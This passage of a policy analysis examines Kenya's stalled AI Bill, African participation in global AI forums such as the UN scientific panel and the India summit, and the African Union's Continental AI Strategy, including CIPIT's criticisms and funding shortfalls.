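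CIPIT asks that second question in its own commentary. It welcomes the Bill's attention to human rights, an area in which Kenya scored 6.03 out of 100 in the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI. But it finds that the Bill does not set risk criteria based on how Kenyans already use AI, and provides too little detail on how companies could test products under supervision. It also questions whether Kenya needs a new office when the data protection commissioner might do the job, and whether binding law should come before the country finishes its national AI policy.

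The Bill's offences cover banned systems, unassessed high-risk systems and misuse of AI by public bodies, as well as harms from synthetic media such as deepfakes. CIPIT's objection that they focus narrowly on synthetic media is therefore less convincing. Its point about risk criteria, which Onyango shares, is stronger. He wants the Commissioner to publish a framework for measuring risk within a year of the law taking effect.

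Omino wrote her foreword before the Bill existed, so she was not assessing it. By the standard she sets there, the drafters' poor choice of what to borrow is a bigger problem than the borrowing itself. They kept the EU's risk tiers but left out its division of duties and its reach over foreign companies.

### The Bill's prospects and the missing budget

The Senate's information and communications technology committee rejected the Bill in October 2026. Its members thought the penalties and ongoing compliance duties would drive local developers out of a young market, according to *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026). Many of those developers are start-ups that adapt open-source tools and have thin margins. The committee's concern about costs resembles the Center for Data Innovation's, but the committee also objected to prison terms, and those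 do not come from the EU AI Act, which sets fines.

Whitehead reported in December that the committee wants legislation to wait for a national policy, but its recommendation is not a vote by the full Senate. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a parliamentary tracker entry last updated in August, shows a first reading on 2 April and no recorded vote. Kenya therefore still has no dedicated AI law.

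The policy that the committee wants to wait for is already in draft. The ICT ministry opened it to public comment in 2026, and it proposes oversight structures that could overlap with Nyamu's Commissioner, according to Capital FM. The data protection commissioner has also issued draft guidance on AI. Waiting could give the government time to decide which body is in charge. It would also leave Kenyans relying for longer on the Data Protection Act and other general laws, which cover only some of the harms AI can cause.

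Whichever body takes charge will need money. In its National AI Strategy for 2025 to 2030, Kenya's government expected regulation to develop gradually, according to EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). The government put the strategy's cost at about 152 billion shillings (roughly $1.2 billion) over five years, but Capital FM found no dedicated allocation for it in the 2026/27 budget. Nyamu's Bill would let the Commissioner accept grants and donations on top of money from the National Assembly. If Parliament provided little, the office could come to depend on donors, some of them probably foreign.

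## Africa's voice in global forums and the African Union's strategy

Kenya's Senate can shelve a domestic AI bill, but governments negotiate other AI norms at summits and in UN bodies. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes Africa's presence in these discussions as limited. Whether that is right depends on the forum and the measure used. Africa has 18 percent of the world's people, according to the strategy, while its 54 states make up 28 percent of the UN's 193 members.

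### Who has a seat

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the technology's opportunities and risks, has 40 members. Eight are African, as Tombe and Kilungu note in *Priorities for Africa* (2026), a brief for the Stimson Center, an American think tank on international security. Africans therefore hold 20 percent of the seats, which is slightly more than Africa's share of the world's population but less than its share of states. The members are independent experts, so none of the eight speaks for an African government.

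Africa had a weaker presence at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, which the organisers presented as a chance for Global South countries to cooperate. Lillian Nalwoga of CIPESA counted two African heads of state, from Mauritius and Seychelles, and ministers from Egypt, Kenya, Rwanda and Togo. Eleven African countries endorsed the summit's declaration. Nalwoga compares this with a total of 92 countries, but does not make clear whether all 92 endorsed it. If they did, African states were 12 percent of the endorsers. She contrasts African turnout with the dominant presence of technology companies and northern delegations, but gives no figures for either.

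Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (2026), an article on the African Union's role in AI rule-making, Spiniello warns that participation can be formally broad while control over agendas, concepts and infrastructure stays concentrated. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports general calls for inclusion at the meeting but does not break down the participants by region.

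| Forum | African presence | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 8 of 40 experts | Assessments of the evidence |
| India AI Impact Summit | 2 heads of state, ministers from 4 countries, 11 endorsements | A non-binding declaration |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 54 African states | Discussion and shared practice |

None of the three makes binding rules. The EU AI Act is the foreign AI law that most directly affects African exporters, but no African state has a vote in the institutions that passed it, and sending more African delegates to summits would not change that.

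### From attending to changing a text

A government can send a delegation that never speaks, or one that speaks without changing the final text. Examples of Africans speaking are easy to find. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Morocco's UN Envoy Calls for Inclusive Global AI Governance* that Morocco's UN ambassador, Omar Hilale, called for an inclusive global framework before the Geneva meeting. Omino spoke at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, a UN gathering that does not negotiate rules. She does not appear to have commented publicly on the India summit, the scientific panel or the Global Dialogue.

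Influence is harder to show. Rwanda co-chaired the India summit's working group on human capital, which gave it a role in the preparations. The closest thing to evidence of a changed outcome comes from Research ICT Africa's *Learning from the Just AI Conference*, in which researchers reflect on a meeting of African scholars and policymakers. They believe that wider participation by researchers and civil society helped shift the India summit towards development and broader access to AI, but add that these groups still had limited influence over the agenda and decisions.

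Those two judgments are hard to reconcile. Nalwoga thinks African civil society was largely sidelined at the same event. India also chose the summit's theme, "welfare for all", and may have moved the agenda in that direction regardless of who attended. None of these accounts identifies a clause that African states added to a global AI text or kept out of one.

The low number of endorsements is also ambiguous. Nalwoga suggests that the organisers consulted Africans too little, or that the summit's agenda did not match their priorities. Some governments may not have sent anyone with the authority to sign. Refusing to endorse a declaration is also a way for a state to use its voice, though it doesn't change the text.

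African influence is more likely to be found in the debate over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a human decision. The African Union has called for a legally binding agreement on them, and in 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject with overwhelming support. But this shows only that African governments agreed with most others. Tombe and Kilungu write that African policymakers largely debate the issue in private, and they urge the African Union to take part in the UN talks.

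The AU's strategy attributes this weak influence to practical problems. Most meetings take place in expensive cities in rich countries, African officials often learn of them late, and many lack the technical background to follow the discussion. Some of the African experts who do speak have moved abroad. The AU Commission therefore wants to agree on common positions before major events, train diplomats and bid to host meetings in Africa.

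The African Observatory on Responsible AI, a research body, consulted experts across the continent for a submission to the Global Dialogue. It asked the UN to pay for travel and hold sessions in African cities, and proposed that organisers publish a record of whose input shaped the final decisions. The record would cost little and would help most with the lack of evidence about influence, since outsiders could see whether a delegation had changed the text or only attended.

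Technology companies influence policy in African capitals as well as at summits. In *Multilateralism*, an interview with the AI Now Institute, Chinasa Okolo (2026), who works on AI policy at the UN, says that Meta helped draft national AI strategies in African countries, including Nigeria. Okolo also accuses technology companies of pressing governments to weaken data privacy rules. If Okolo is right, a government could arrive at a global forum with a position that a foreign company helped write.

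### Why global forums would not be enough

Tombe and Kilungu argue that Africa needs global AI governance but that such governance alone cannot protect Africans. People experience the harm from AI where they live, and they depend on their own state to enforce any promise made in Geneva, even though that state may be causing the harm.

The main example is Kenya's 2024 protests against a bill that would have raised taxes on everyday goods. Activists used AI to translate information about the bill, and developers built a chatbot that explained its 300 pages clause by clause. Networks of social media accounts, many created during the protests, posted pro-government hashtags with identical text and AI-generated pictures. Some showed protesters with Russian flags, to suggest foreign meddling. The government ordered an internet shutdown.

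Tombe and Kilungu attribute the pro-government campaign to the state, but coordinated posting alone does not prove that officials ran it. Their Ethiopian example has a similar weakness. A former state minister shared an AI-generated video urging Ethiopia to acquire the Eritrean port of Assab, which is better evidence of a politician spreading propaganda than of government policy. The shutdown supports their argument more strongly, because it was an act of the government itself and forbidding it would not have required an AI treaty.

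They recommend national oversight of AI, more cooperation between countries of the Global South, and the African Union's participation in the weapons talks. A national AI regulator would have to police its own government, as Kenya's data protection commissioner does. A country can't regulate the drones its neighbour's rebels buy abroad, so an international agreement on weapons could help where national law cannot.

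### The African Union's alternative

The Continental AI Strategy is the main African-led attempt to connect national law with global negotiation. The AU Commission prepared it with technical support from UNESCO and contributions from Africa's regional economic blocs. Its summary sets out five focus areas:

- using AI for development, in fields such as farming, health and education
- reducing the risks to people, societies and the environment
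- building infrastructure, datasets and skills
- cooperating within Africa and with other regions
- raising public and private investment

A later chapter adds governance and regulation as a sixth area. The difference is probably due to loose editing, since governance is already first among the summary's 15 areas for action.

Under the strategy's "local first" principle, Africans should develop and use AI primarily to address African problems, using local talent and respecting local customs. The principle gives a general direction but leaves most practical choices open, such as whether a hospital should use a proven foreign test for tuberculosis or a less accurate local one.

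The AU still takes foreign law into account under its "local first" approach. It lists the EU AI Act and a Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025 among the practices that African regulators should consider. It asks governments to enforce and amend existing laws, such as those on consumer protection and data, and then to look for gaps. The AU also plans to draft model AI laws that each state can adapt.

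This order of work would address much of Yilma and Mutung'u's objection to copying, because a government would study its own situation before borrowing anything. The strategy also recommends risk-based regulation, so the drafters of an African bill that sorts AI systems by risk may be following the African Union as well as the European Union. Omino has published a similar position on foreign models, but she does not appear to have commented on the strategy.

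### CIPIT's three criticisms

*An In-Depth Analysis of the AU -AI Continental Strategy*, from Omino's centre, CIPIT, welcomes the "local first" principle as a way to move control over AI towards Africa, but criticises the strategy on three counts. The analysis does not name Omino, so the criticisms are the centre's.

CIPIT's first objection is that the African Union has produced too many overlapping documents. Before the strategy, the Union's development agency had issued a white paper and a roadmap on AI. CIPIT fears that countries will enforce different priorities, and that some will fall back on established approaches such as the EU's without asking whether they fit. The documents are easy to confuse because *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI for Africa*, a roadmap from the Union's expert panel on emerging technologies (APET), also calls itself a "Continental Strategy".

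A wider study, *Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025), supports the criticism. Written for the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, it examines 99 African Union policy documents and statements from 2017 to 2024. Apart from the strategy and a few directives, most were broader digital policies or communiqués, with non-binding mandates, overlapping drafts and fragmented coordination.

CIPIT also complains that the drafters consulted experts from across the continent but paid too little attention to the most vulnerable users. It wants women, people with disabilities and rural Africans to have a way to report whether the strategy is working for them. The strategy's acknowledgements fit this account, since they list mostly officials of the African Union, regional blocs and UN agencies. In October 2026, David Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* reported on a new Africa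 Public Interest AI Council that will advise governments on public participation and local languages, among other subjects. An advisory council could help, but it would not give these users a way to submit complaints.

The third criticism is that the strategy relies partly on foreign funding and technical help, which CIPIT warns can let foreign supporters define the African agenda. CIPIT also describes African participation in global policy discussions as often "tokenistic", a judgment from a 2024 briefing by Melody Musoni, but offers no count of its own. The description fits the turnout in India better than the UN panel, where eight seats in 40 are more than a token.

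A later agreement between the African Union and Google tests CIPIT's warning. On 17 February 2026, during the India summit, the AU Commission signed a memorandum of understanding with the company on AI and cloud infrastructure, using the strategy as a guide. The African Union (2026) presents the deal as a way to build "sovereign digital capacity". That is a strange description of a partnership with an American supplier, especially as the strategy aims for AI in Africa to depend mainly on African investment.

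The deal could still be worthwhile if it brings in computing power that governments can't otherwise afford. Whether CIPIT's concerns are justified depends on what the service will cost once the introductory prices end and usage grows, and on what data the company will receive. Okolo advises governments considering such services to ask about both.

### Progress by late 2026

The AU divided the strategy's five-year timetable into two phases. In the first, from 2025 to 2026, the AU and its members were to write national strategies, set up governance bodies, raise money and train staff. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects start in 2028.

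Governments have made the most progress on writing strategies. The AU counted six national AI strategies in July 2024, and by mid-2026 there were 15 to 17. The AU's own plan may not have caused much of this growth, since it listed ten other countries, including Kenya and Nigeria, that were already working on AI policies. The East African Community's ministers now have a draft regional strategy to consider (Whitehead, 2026, *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*).

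Omino said in 2025 that Kenya's government had decided not to publish its implementation plan, but an implementation roadmap is now public, as Williams reported in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* (2026). The roadmap's targets include more than 100,000 kilometres of optical fibre by 2027.

Funding is the weak point. Paul Kimumwe, who reviewed African AI policies for CIPESA in July 2026, found that most countries other than Kenya had not estimated what their strategies would cost. Kenya's 2026/27 budget gives the technology sector 8.6 billion shillings, mainly for broadband, digital skills and online government services. Some of that spending would help AI indirectly, but the total is far below the roughly 30 billion shillings a year implied by the five-year estimate in Kenya's AI strategy.

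The African Union's May 2025 policy dialogue drew participants from more than 40 African countries, according to the Union. *African Union Champions AI for Africa's Socioeconomic Transformation*, a report from Ethiopia's state news agency, ENA, describes a five-year plan under which the Union helps its members include AI in their development plans. But in its submission to the UN, written after the India summit, the African Observatory on Responsible AI found that AI governance still lacked an institutional home in Africa. It described projects that start from nothing, run out of funds and collapse, after which someone else starts again.

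Turobov reads the gap between plans and means more generously, arguing that the African Union deliberately sets goals beyond its present capacity to attract money and political support. The documents he studied openly describe the obstacles, including some 590 million Africans without electricity. This plausibly explains why the Union writes ambitious plans, but a study of documents cannot show whether the method works. Turobov considers meeting the strategy's early targets the decisive test, and national budgets suggest that most governments have not yet passed it.

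### One strategy for many legal systems

African states inherited different kinds of law. Kenya and Nigeria follow the common law, in which court rulings bind later courts, while Senegal and Gabon have civil law systems built around written codes. The AU's strategy can cover all these states because it is not binding, and the AU promises each member support suited to its infrastructure, skills and existing legislation.

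A binding AI treaty would be harder to agree on. The African Union adopted its convention on cybersecurity and data protection, the Malabo Convention, in 2014, and it took almost nine years to enter into force. An AI treaty that took as long would enter into force in the mid-2030s. By Kimumwe's count, 40 African countries have passed data protection laws, but only 16 have ratified the convention. Governments were evidently much more willing to pass their own laws than to bind themselves to a common text.

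Smaller groups of countries could move faster. According to the Observatory, six French-speaking West African countries have worked with the African Union's development agency on shared guidelines for ethical AI. A common language and similar legal traditions probably helped. The East African Community will find it harder to agree on guidelines because its members have different legal traditions. Kenya and Uganda inherited English law, while the law of Burundi and the Democratic Republic of Congo derives from Belgium's.

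The Observatory warns that if everything is left to national governments, with no enforceable continental standards, companies can choose the country with the weakest rules. It proposes interoperability, in which national rules may differ but rest on shared principles and work together. For example, African regulators could accept the same format for impact assessments and leave courts and penalties to national law.
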